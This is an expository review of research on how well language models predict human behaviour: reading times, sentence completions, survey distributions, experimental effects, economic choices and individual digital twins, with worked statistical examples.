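Jacobs and Grobol attribute the difference from the reading studies to the task. Someone completing a sentence has time to consider its meaning and choose a fitting word, and larger models are better at this. A reader has to recognise a word that is already there, and simple statistics about neighbouring words may be more useful for that. The smaller models' predictions were closer to counts of five-word sequences, while people's completions were only weakly related to those counts. Michaelov and Levy cite a 2026 study in which better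 language models also more closely matched the N400, a brain response that comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears.

However, even the best model in the cloze study did not match people very closely. Its probabilities had a correlation of about 0.49 with the human ones, and it typically gave a probability of only about a quarter to words that three-quarters of people wrote. This is a large error if the goal is to match a population. The match also levelled off during training and declined slightly at the end, and the largest model tested was tiny compared with those of 2026. The study therefore does not rule out that sentence completions will eventually show the same reversal as reading times.

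### Making models forget

If excess memory is the problem, limiting it should help, and in several attempts it has. Models fit reading times better when researchers restrict their input to the last few words, or give recent words more weight than distant ones. For deeply nested sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", it helps to weaken the model's access to very common words, which readers are unlikely to retain. Both explanations of the reversal predict that shortening the context will help, so these results don't favor either one.

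The obvious way to keep a model from knowing too much is to limit its training text. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, asks teams to train models on 100 million words or fewer, about 40% of them from speech to children or material written for them. Models can learn a good deal of grammar from this much text, but Oh and Linzen say it is still unknown whether they still have superhuman memory. People also learn from more than words. Most know that bananas are yellow from having seen them, so a model trained on only as much text as a child encounters may lack knowledge that every reader has.

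Other proposals don't change the training text. One is to raise the temperature, which has improved the fit in at least one study. Oh and Linzen also suggest making models unlearn particular facts, rewarding them for near misses (such as another city in place of *Tupelo*), or returning to older designs that must compress all the preceding text into a fixed-size summary. None of these changes would make a model better at its original task, and most would make it worse.

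The contests show that training took models past the human level at predicting the next word, the one task it directly rewards, and that models passed ordinary readers while they were still small and could barely write a coherent story. That agrees with Yudkowsky's claim that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task. But some of the lead comes from knowing facts, such as where Elvis was born, and from remembering every word of the last chapter. Neither takes the deep understanding of people that he imagined in a perfect predictor. Researchers have not yet measured how much of the lead remains once a model's knowledge and memory are matched to a person's. There may also be no single correct amount for a model to forget, because readers know different things, and a reader from Tupelo, where Elvis was born, will not slow down where other readers do.

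## Whether better language models are better at simulating groups of people

The reading studies showed that a better predictor of text can be a worse model of a reader. Surveys and experiments allow a similar comparison for groups, where the model has to match a population rather than one person. A pollster, for example, only needs to know what share of voters support a new tax, and a language model that could supply such shares would be much cheaper than a survey.

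### Scoring a predicted split

Suppose that 80% of a group choose answer A and 20% choose B, and a model predicts a split of 70 to 30. The model has put ten percentage points of the answers in the wrong place. Someone who knew nothing about the group and guessed 50 to 50 would have misplaced thirty. The model's score is

100 × (1 − 10/30) ≈ 67.

A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split scores 0. A model scores 33 if it predicts that everyone will choose A, and −33 if it predicts that 40% will.

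*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this score to test 45 language models on 20 collections of human answers. The collections include opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, gambles, moral dilemmas and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. Each prompt describes a group, and the model predicts what share of the group chose each answer to a multiple-choice question. The test has 7,167 questions about broad populations and 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

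The simple formula fails when people split evenly, because it divides by the even guess's error, which is then zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the even guess's average error over the whole collection. If that average were twenty points, the 70/30 prediction would score 50 instead of 67.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had the highest score, 40.8, meaning that it closed about two-fifths of the gap between an even guess and the real answers. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6. Most of the models scored less than 20, and ten did worse than an even guess.

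Within each model family, larger models generally scored higher. Multiplying the number of parameters by a given factor raised the score by roughly the same amount each time, so each further point required adding more parameters than the last. Letting a model reason at length before it answered made almost no difference. With more reasoning, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.8 to 39.5. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes a model's answers too rational, since many people answer such questions using quick rules of thumb.

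The models did best on surveys of stated opinions and worse on what people would choose in a gamble or a moral dilemma. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found a similar difference for online security and privacy, where the average score was 65.9 out of 100 for attitudes and 56.1 for behaviour. On questions about manipulating others, conspiracy theories and how funny jokes are, even the best models in *SimBench* often did worse than if they had guessed that every answer was equally common. Post-training may discourage models from answering as people with disapproved views would, though that is a less obvious explanation for the results on jokes.

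Scores also fell when the prompt named a particular group instead of the general population. The loss was about one point for groups defined by gender and ten for groups defined by how religious people are. The researchers picked questions on which groups differ, so the loss on ordinary questions is presumably smaller.

### Post-training and the spread of answers

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. On questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and reached zero at about 80% of the maximum entropy, which for a question with two answers is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On questions that divided people more evenly, the base models did better.

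The proposed explanation depends on the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training on text minimises D(*p*‖*q*), which is infinite if the model gives no probability to an answer that people give. Reinforcement learning, as developers commonly apply it in post-training, minimises a divergence in the reverse direction, D(*q*‖*σ*), where *σ* is a target distribution that favours highly rated answers. This direction penalises missing answers much less. For the wavering speaker, who says *yes* 70% of the time, a model that always answers *yes* has an infinite D(*p*‖*q*), but its D(*q*‖*p*) is only log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.5 bits.

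A model that cannot match its target exactly will therefore tend to give the target's most common answer. Even a model that could match the target would give too narrow a range of answers if the raters had liked some answers much more than others.

The scoring may exaggerate the base models' advantage on divisive questions. The scores divide by an average, so an even guess gets 100 on any question that splits people evenly. A base model that spreads its predictions evenly can therefore do well on those questions even if its predictions reflect nothing about the group. The researchers also read the base models' predictions from their next-token probabilities but asked the post-trained models to write out percentages. In their statistical breakdown, post-training added about 6.5 points on average, probably through better instruction-following, and subtracted about 1.7 points by making the output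 less varied.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models matched two large surveys much more closely when they had to state the distribution of a whole group's answers than when they gave a single answer each time. It used a measure of distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. On the General Social Survey, an American survey, the distance was 0.011 to 0.023 for stated distributions and 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, it was about 0.04 for stated distributions and 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers.

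An ideal predictor would give the same results with both methods, since drawing many answers at random reproduces the probabilities behind them. Here the results differ, so a model can describe a group's disagreements fairly well and still fail to reproduce them when it answers as one member at a time.

### Scaling with the training text held fixed

The models in *SimBench* differ in size, training text and post-training, which makes it hard to say why some do better. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* by testing 85 base models that share one design and learned from the same collection of web text. The models differ in training computation, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and in how the developers divided it between a larger model and more text. For each amount of computation, the team used the division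 that worked best.

The models faced three tasks:

- **Surveys.** In the World Values Survey, a model predicts how the answers of a narrowly defined group divide. Country, sex, age, education, class, religiosity and living in a town or in the country together define the group.
- **Psychology experiments.** In Psych-101, a large collection of experiments, a model predicts each choice that a participant makes.
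- **Life courses.** Americans' Changing Lives is a study that questioned the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. A model predicts a person's answer in the last round from the earlier rounds.

Only the survey task compares distributions directly, since the other two score predictions about individual participants.

In all three tasks, the loss fell by nearly the same amount each time computation grew by the same factor. Computation alone accounted for 85% of the variation in loss (r²) on the survey, 97% on the experiments and 88% on the life courses. Predicting web pages evidently teaches a model something about how people fill in questionnaires and play laboratory games.

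These models are too weak to be useful simulators, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 larger base models from seven families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They combined each model's results on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming into a single score for general ability. This score accounted for 60% of the variation in how well the models matched Canadians' answers, but only 8% for people in Myanmar and 6% for those in Pakistan.

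The likely reason is the training text. The team counted how often the ten largest cities of each region appear in a sample of web text, and found that general ability predicted success much better for the regions with more mentions (a rank correlation of 0.8). A model trained on little text by or about people in Myanmar has to infer their opinions from those of other people, and being good at mathematics doesn't make up for the missing information.

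More training does help with such groups. Among the 85 controlled models, training compute accounted for 90% of the variation in loss on Myanmar. This relationship probably weakens among the larger models because their developers chose different training texts and had different aims.

The best of the larger models had a divergence of 0.48 from the answers in Myanmar, compared with 0.23 for India. Ziems and colleagues write that 83 times more computation might bring the 0.48 close to zero. This assumes that every tenfold increase in computation subtracts another 0.25, but at that rate the divergence would soon become negative, which is impossible. The general law they state for their fits is a power law, in which the loss shrinks by a constant proportion with each tenfold increase and never reaches zero. If 0.25 were the exponent of that law, 83 times the computation would leave a divergence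 of about 0.16.

### Experiments that larger models predict no better

For at least a third of the experiments in Psych-101, predictions of people's behavior are unlikely to improve much with scale. The difference between experiments is clearest in games where a participant repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. When the payouts were stable and unrelated to one another, larger models predicted people's choices better than smaller ones did. In one such experiment, the best of the larger models predicted 72% of choices, and the team estimates that about 40 times more computation would raise this to 90%. But in a game where the payouts were related, so that people could learn about one machine by trying another, extra computation brought no improvement.

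Simulations of risk aversion studies, in which people choose between gambles, also scaled poorly. The same was true for some experiments on people who differ in patience and for one that compared people with and without amnesia.

To test whether the models only lacked practice with these tasks, Ziems and colleagues trained seven Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on Psych-101 itself. The largest models then beat the smallest on two experiments that had scaled well before, but not on four of the five that had scaled worst, including a study of risky choices. On the fifth, an experiment about patience, larger models did do better after the training. That experiment may have scaled badly before because its participants were unlike the people who write most of the text on the web.

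Models may still be able to learn human biases despite these results. The team found no relation between how much the simulation of an experiment improved with scale and the branch of psychology the experiment came from. They also point out that a person's attitude to risk can change from one session to the next. Some of these choices may therefore be impossible for anyone to predict. If so, the entropy floor partly explains the flat curve.

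For seven of the experiments, the weak point was that lower loss was only weakly associated with higher accuracy. This can happen even when nothing has failed. For example, an overconfident predictor of the wavering speaker can greatly reduce its loss by learning the true probabilities, but its best guess is still *yes*, so its accuracy doesn't improve.

Progress in predicting life courses may be too slow to matter. The best of the larger models correctly predicted 65% of the answers in the last round, and another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times more computation. The team estimated that accuracy would never exceed about 77%. Nobody knows how much better an ideal predictor could do, because what someone said in 2011 may contain no sign of an illness or a divorce in 2015.

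### The direction and size of experimental effects

Social scientists often care more about what would change a group's mind than about what the group thinks. To predict the result of an experiment, a researcher can have a language model answer as people who saw a message and as people who didn't, then compare each group's average answer.

Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychologist at Harvard, and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that weren't yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of the results can't explain the success. But GPT-4 estimated the effects at about twice their real size, as the economist Steve Bickley stresses in a commentary. A campaign could therefore use such predictions to choose the more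 persuasive of two messages, but not to decide whether either is worth paying for.

In a replication of 154 psychology experiments, described in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which an effect depends on who the participants are or on the circumstances. Hoq and Weninger (2026) report in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* that GPT-4 also often produced a significant effect where the original study had found none.

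A simulation can exaggerate an effect just because its answers vary too little. Psychologists usually report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose a message raises people's support for a policy by 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and their answers have a standard deviation of 2. Then *d* is 0.2, a small effect. A model could get the 0.4 points right, but if its simulated people's answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5, *d* is 0.8, which psychologists call large.

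The strongest models of autumn 2026 still have this fault. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) simulated 15 experiments with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a smaller Qwen model. All four got the direction of the effect right about 80% of the time. The Qwen model's estimates of *d* were off by 0.8 on average, and those of the three stronger models by 1.3 to 3.9. In one pair of conditions, each stronger model's simulated participants showed no variation. Since *d* grows without limit as the spread shrinks, a few nearly unanimous groups may account for much of these average errors.

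The team reduced this fault by training the Qwen model further on human data, including artificial sets of participants whose averages and spreads matched those of published experiments. On the same 15 experiments, which were not used in this training, the resulting model, Chiron, got the direction right 90% of the time and was off by only 0.22 in *d*. It also correctly showed no significant effect in 14 comparisons where people had shown none, while the other models did so in two to five.

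Ye and colleagues attribute the narrow spread in the stronger models to post-training. That fits what *SimBench* found with 13 matched pairs, but the four models here differ in too many other ways to establish that post-training is the cause.

Exaggeration doesn't always grow with ability, either. In one experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried a label from an AI fact-checker. Hoq and Weninger had three models answer in each participant's place. Whether a headline carried a label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings. The figure was 0.2% for GPT-5.2 (the most capable of the three), 0.1% for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and 17% for a Llama model with 3 billion.

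*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) reports a simulation that underestimated the effect of an AI facilitator on group discussions. In the original experiment, groups of five had to pool facts that only some members knew, and the facilitator led them to bring up 2.9 more facts on average. In groups simulated with Anthropic's Sonnet model, the facilitator added only 1.0. Real people leave things unsaid in meetings, but the simulated groups brought up 27.2 of the 30 facts without the facilitator, so they had no room to improve by 2.9.

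### Decision models compared with language models

Some of these problems come from making a language model act as one respondent at a time. Decision models, a new type of AI system, avoid this. A decision model receives a description of a situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. In November, *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten decision models with eight language models.

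One test used a survey that asks American households how they would respond if their earnings unexpectedly rose or fell by 10%. The four decision models that score highest on general decision benchmarks matched the distribution of answers better than every language model. Most of the language models matched it less closely than assigning equal probability to all seven answers would. Yet they predicted the most common answer about as well as the four decision models.

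In economic games about sharing money, trusting strangers and taking risks, the language models were better at picking typical answers, and the leading decision models were better at matching the spread of people's answers. Using only one of these standards can be misleading. Typicality, for example, is measured as the chance that a model's answer is more common among people than the answer of a randomly chosen person. In a group that answers *yes*, *no* and *maybe* in the proportions 70, 20 and 10, a model that always says *yes* gives the more common answer 30% of the time. A person drawn from the same group does so only 23% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1). Several language models likewise scored as more typical than real people.

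The third test came from a real hiring process. Applicants to a call centre had chosen between an ordinary office job and one with, for example, the option to work from home, at various wages. As the wage gap changed, the applicants' choices shifted gradually from one job to the other, as did those of the leading decision models. The language models' choices switched almost all at once, as though every applicant valued working from home equally. Before comparing, the researchers removed the 25–30% of applicants who seemed to choose at random, and hardly any model reproduced their inattention.

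Saxena and colleagues show that decision models are better stand-ins for a varied population when used in this way, but it is less clear that they have learned more about people. The decision models produced probabilities, while the language models gave 50 single answers for each game. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that language models match a population much better when they give the whole distribution, so a fairer comparison would use percentages from both. The human data were also public before any of the models were trained, so some models may have been trained on the results.

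### What the correlation with general ability supports

In *SimBench*, the simulation scores of eight language models had a correlation of 0.94 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The correlation with competition mathematics was only 0.48. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from −0.34 to 0.89 for mathematics. Better models in early 2025 were better simulators on this benchmark. The correlations suggest that broad knowledge matters more than skill at hard problems, but eight models are too few to establish this.

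The correlation also doesn't show that intelligence is the cause. A model that does well on MMLU-Pro is usually also larger, trained on more text and better at following instructions to write out percentages. The 85 controlled models of Ziems and colleagues are much better evidence about causes, because training computation was the main thing that varied. More computation produced better predictions of survey answers, experimental choices and life courses. But knowledge and reasoning both grow with computation, so even this experiment can't separate their effects.

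The other evidence suggests that knowledge helps models simulate groups. Among the 35 larger models, accuracy in matching Canadians' answers correlated more strongly with scores on two common-sense tests (0.73 and 0.78) than with programming scores (0.38). Extra reasoning hardly changed the *SimBench* scores.

A capable model can also do well on many questions without representing people. *SimBench* includes factual questions, where the task is to predict which answers people believe are correct. If most people get a question right, a model that answers correctly is already close to the distribution of human answers. The same is true of moral or practical questions on which nearly everyone agrees. Post-training helped most on these high-agreement questions.

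Questions on which people are biased or mistaken are more informative, because the usual human answer differs from the best one. Getting better at weighing gambles doesn't help a model predict someone who turns down a good bet out of caution. That prediction depends on how cautious people are and how much their caution varies. Saxena and colleagues warn that the most capable language models often become "hyper-rational" in economic tasks, which makes them less like people.

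The poor scaling on risky choices therefore counts against the idea that general ability automatically brings an understanding of how people behave. It counts only modestly against Yudkowsky's claim that good prediction requires modelling human error, since an objective can reward an ability that models are slow to acquire. The largest model in that comparison had 70 billion parameters and no post-training, and the models trained on the experiments had at most 8 billion. These experiments did not test whether a frontier model could state what percentage of people would choose each option in a gamble, even if it would never choose the worse option itself.

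## Predicting the answers of particular individuals

A simulation can match the percentage of a group that gives each answer and still be wrong about many of the group's members. To predict particular people's answers, researchers usually build digital twins, which are language models given one person's records and asked to answer as that person would. The simplest version puts the records in a general-purpose model's prompt, with no further training.

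### Building and testing a twin

The records range from a few demographic facts to hundreds of survey answers or the transcript of a long conversation. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) stresses that every twin is incomplete because no set of records captures a whole person.

The most comprehensive public set of records is Twin-2K-500, which contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. Most of the questions come from personality tests, and others test reasoning, measure attitudes to money or ask about purchases. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built each digital twin by copying everything one person had answered, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt of GPT-4.1. They then asked the model to fill in a new survey as that person.

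The record must not contain the answers the model is asked to predict, even in other words. If someone tells an interviewer that they go to church every Sunday, a model needs only reading comprehension to predict their answer to a survey question about church attendance.

The score should also be compared with two baselines. Suppose a twin predicts 70% of answers correctly. If a guess from age, sex and political party gets 68%, the rest of the record adds very little. And if people repeat only 72% of their own answers two weeks later, the twin may have little room to improve.

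But a predictor can be right more often than people repeat their own answers. The wavering speaker, who says *yes* 70% of the time, *no* 20% and *maybe* 10%, would repeat an earlier answer only 54% of the time, but always guessing *yes* is right 70% of the time. When there are two possible answers, a person who gives their preferred one with probability *p* repeats themselves with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If people repeat 79.5% of their answers, it could be that everyone wavers a little, with *p* at about 0.88, and an ideal predictor would be right 88% of the time. It could also be that 59% of the answers are fixed and the other 41% are coin tosses, in which case no predictor could do better than 79.5%. The overall rate of agreement is consistent with both, just as Shannon's record of guesses was consistent with more than one entropy.

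### Interviews with a thousand people

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each in the summer of 2024. It asked for their life stories, then about work, health, money, politics and religion, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and had it predict that participant's answers.

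The first version of the study, which used GPT-4o, reported a figure of about 85% for the General Social Survey. This is the share of answers the model predicted correctly divided by the share that participants themselves repeated two weeks later. In the revised version, which leaves out 27 questions that were too similar to the interview questions, GPT-4o predicted 65.6% of the answers and participants repeated 79.5%, a ratio of about 82%. But always choosing the sample's most common answer to each question gets 59.3% right, a ratio of about 75%. GPT-4o therefore closed a little under a third of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency.

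The revised version also tests Claude Opus 5.5, and compares the interviews with other records:

| What the model received | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the participant had written | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| The interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers and the interview | 68.3% | 72.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did about four points better than GPT-4o regardless of what information was in the prompt. With both models, adding the survey and interview improved results by about twelve points over demographic facts. The newer model seems to be better at predicting how Americans answer in general, but not at learning about a particular person from their records.

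The records did not help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions were off by 0.27 on average with demographic facts and by 0.29 with the survey and interview. Predicting the average choice for everybody gives an error of 0.28.

Twins seem to have done much better at reproducing the pattern of one person's five personality traits, with a correlation of 0.86 for the fullest records. But demographic facts alone give 0.73, because most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. The correlation across people, which shows how well the twins rank people on a trait such as extraversion, was only 0.56 for the interview twins.

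Three members of the team, including Park, later co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, and made the revisions afterwards.

### Twins and people in 19 new studies

Peng and colleagues set a harder test in 2025, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. In all, 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel took part across 19 new studies, on subjects such as fake news, luxury goods, privacy and hiring by algorithm. Each person's twin got the same questions. The team registered 164 outcomes in advance.

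Accuracy was one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer that is off by one point scores 0.83. The correlation across people, calculated for each outcome, shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
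| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation improved more, to 0.197, but that still accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

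Twins can get better at ranking people without getting closer to their answers. In the paper's example, one person rates their feeling of lacking control at 2 out of 7, and another with similar demographics rates theirs at 4. The demographic twins answer 3 for both, and the full twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

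Changing the model made little difference. The team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero gave the highest correlation, 0.232.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then describe five patterns in the twins' errors. One, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins differed too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.252 away from the person's own answers, but only 0.175 away from those GPT-4.1 gave with no record.

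They were closer still, at 0.132, to the answers of twins that had only demographic facts. The team takes this as evidence of stereotyping. The comparison is a little unfair because people's answers vary more than predictions need to. If everyone in a group says *yes* 70% of the time, the best guess for each of them is *yes* with or without a detailed record, so two perfect guessers would agree with each other more often than with the people.

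Still, a twin can pass this kind of test. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only demographic facts, its answers matched the ones it gave for an unknown person 75% of the time and the real person's 61% of the time. With the survey and interview, its answers matched the ones for an unknown person 64% of the time and the real person's 73%.

The twins showed representation bias, meaning that they were more accurate for some people than for others. They did better for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious habits. People with more education and higher incomes may be better represented in the training text. The advantage for moderates could have a simpler cause, since a model that tends to answer near the middle of the scale will do best with people who are near the middle.

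The twins' answers also had ideological biases. Compared with the answers of their human counterparts, they showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for health care, and more acceptance of hiring algorithms. They also described targeted advertising as less intrusive and indicated using Netflix and TikTok less.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality, in which the twins' answers showed too much knowledge and reasoning. The twins' human counterparts knew far less about companies' fees and surcharges than the answers reflected, and had a weaker intuition for numbers. The twins' records included 85 answers to tests of cognitive ability, so the model had evidence of each person's limits. But a poor score on a reasoning test doesn't reveal which facts about fees a person has never come across. Large models have the same problem when they are used to model readers, because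 they have learned facts, such as where Elvis was born, that many readers don't know.

The twins also didn't show the attraction effect, a well-known bias that the human participants did show. When people choose between two options, adding a third that is clearly worse than one of the original two makes them choose that original option more often. Peng and colleagues also count the absence of a related bias, the compromise effect, as a failure of the twins, but their human participants didn't show it either.

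Other results suggest that "hyper-rational" is not quite the right word, because the twins sometimes answered less like rational agents than like people familiar with psychology research. People tend to stay with the default option. In these studies, the human participants did so with a green energy plan but not with organ donation. The twins showed no default effect for green energy but a strong one for organ donation, the subject of a famous 2003 paper. A reminder to think about accuracy also made the twins more careful about sharing false headlines, as earlier research would predict, but had no reliable effect on the human participants.

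### Why more records don't always help

Detailed records helped a great deal in predicting answers to the General Social Survey but hardly at all in the 19 new studies. The choice of model can't explain this, because even GPT-4o gained twelve points on the survey. The difference probably comes from how closely the records relate to the questions. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain a direct answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. The other survey answers are also closely related to the ones being predicted. A record of someone's personality and spending is much less useful for predicting whether they would trust a hiring algorithm.

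HugAgent, a test by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, makes this distinction. According to the Chinese news article *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (虎嗅网, 2026), the team interviewed 54 people about health care, public surveillance and housing. The best model correctly inferred a person's current beliefs 77.6% of the time, but correctly predicted their answers about new hypothetical situations only 68.6% of the time. The participants were 85.7% consistent with their own answers after two weeks.

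The interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%. Further rounds of interviewing did not bring steady gains, and one Qwen model got slightly worse. On health care, when GPT-4o predicted that someone would change their position, it was right about the direction 89% of the time, but it was right about whether they would change at all only 49% of the time. Evidently it could predict what would move people in each direction, but not how much it would take to change each person's position.

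A long record can even hinder prediction. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) used the Twin-2K-500 questions about whether people would buy a product at a given price. With the full record, the small model GPT-5.4-nano correctly predicted 57% of the answers in one wave of the survey and 56% in another. Random guessing would get 50%, and people gave the same answer in both waves 85% of the time.

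The team then replaced the record with evidence from seven questions, about restraint in spending and a taste for unusual brands, and added a rule for when to use it. Accuracy rose to about 62% in both waves, for people and products not used to choose the questions or the rule. Larger models that read the full record did not do significantly better.

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found a related effect with fictional personas. When they gave the personas more attributes, the models' internal representations of them became more alike. In one model, the average distance between personas fell by nearly 60%. This counts against the idea that a longer description always makes a simulated person more distinct. It doesn't show that the models became less accurate about anyone, since the personas had no real counterparts.

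### Personality and style in writing

Most digital twins choose among a few listed answers, but people also reveal themselves in what they write. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had each model answer a 60-question personality test as the person who wrote them. The posts didn't consistently make the models more accurate, and accuracy didn't improve steadily with longer extracts. The models did best with people near the average, and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes.

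The researchers also gave the models a person's true personality scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 could use these to give fitting answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So it could imitate some kinds of people fairly well once it had a description of their personality, but either it had trouble inferring personality from the posts or the posts didn't reveal it. The models in this study are old, and the interview results suggest that a newer model can learn something about personality from two hours of conversation.

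The accuracy of the predictions depended much more on the content of those interviews than on the participants' way of speaking. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed that way of speaking, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%.

There is less evidence on whether models can write like a particular person. In one of the 19 studies, people and their twins wrote about an experience of feeling grateful or out of control. Each person's text was closer in meaning to their own twin's than to a randomly chosen twin's. This is a sign of individuality, but the similarity might come from subject matter alone, for example if a parent and their twin both wrote about children.

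In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had 30 people edit short summaries of encyclopedia articles to suit either children or busy managers. They had GPT-4o do the same as a simulated participant. For children, GPT-4o's versions averaged 157 tokens and the people's averaged 88. GPT-4o's were also easier to read and had a less varied vocabulary, although longer texts tend to repeat more words anyway. Some of the people seem to have saved effort by just cutting sentences, a human habit that the simulation did not reproduce.

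The same experiment tested whether GPT-4o could learn a person's preferences from their edits. It correctly noted that one user had shortened a summary significantly, but such notes didn't make its later summaries shorter. The simulated participants were not copies of the 30 people, so the comparison shows that GPT-4o differs from people in general, not that it fails to imitate anyone in particular.

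Yudkowsky's "mongo" example imagines a mind that gives a 20% chance to the nonsense word a particular speaker says next, and no current system comes near that. The best twin in Park and colleagues' main comparison picks the right answer from a short list 73% of the time, while always picking the most common answer would be right 59% of the time. A more direct test would measure how much lower a model's log loss on a person's new writing is after it reads that person's earlier work than after it reads someone else's work on the same subjects.

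### Noise, missing information and weak models

Log loss also gives a way to divide up a twin's shortfall. Let *A* be the answer, *R* the record, and *Z* everything lasting about the person, including what is in the record. Then

log loss = H(*A*|*Z*) + I(*A*; *Z*|*R*) + D.

H(*A*|*Z*) is the noise that would remain even for someone who knew the person completely. I(*A*; *Z*|*R*) is the extra loss from information missing from the record, which is Corielli's sufficiency gap applied to a person. D is the extra loss that arises because the model doesn't make the best use of the record.

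Suppose each person in a group prefers one of two answers and gives it nine times in ten. An ideal reader of the record can tell which answer someone prefers with 80% certainty, and so gives that answer a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The reader's expected loss is 0.47 bits from noise plus 0.36 from missing information. A twin that always picks the same answer as the ideal reader, but gives it a probability of 0.95, adds 0.35 bits through overconfidence. Its total loss is 1.18 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit it would get by giving each answer a probability of 0.5. Its relative accuracy would still be high, at 90%, because it is right 74% of the time and people repeat their own answers 82% of the time.

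Studies of twins mostly score single answers, so they allow only rough estimates of these parts. On the General Social Survey, the twin with the fullest record got 27% of the answers wrong. If the questions all had two options, even an ideal predictor would get 12% to 20% wrong, so noise would account for between two-fifths and three-quarters of the twin's errors. Noise explains much less of the failure on the economic games. The interview twins' choices correlated at 0.11 with people's own, and correcting for inconsistency in both sets of choices raised this only to 0.19.

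The models also fail to use information they have. Given the survey and interview, an open model with 27 billion parameters correctly predicted 69.0% of the answers. After training on other participants' answers to the same questions, it correctly predicted 75.2% from the same records. Some of this gain may come from learning how common each answer is, but none of it comes from new facts about the person. The improvement from selecting seven questions about spending also suggests that the models don't make full use of what they are given.

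It is harder to say how much the records leave out. Peng and colleagues trained a standard statistical method on up to 650 people's answers to each new question, using the full Twin-2K-500 records. The correlation between its predictions and other people's answers stayed below 0.29, and the team concludes that the records contain limited information about the new answers. But 650 people is a small sample for learning how hundreds of earlier answers relate to a new one, so a better method might predict more accurately from the same records.

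The role of post-training is the least clear. It may well have produced the twins' approval of technology and their reluctance to be ignorant, but Peng and colleagues point out that the training text or the developer's standing instructions could also be responsible. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version on the same people's records would help settle this, as such comparisons did for groups.

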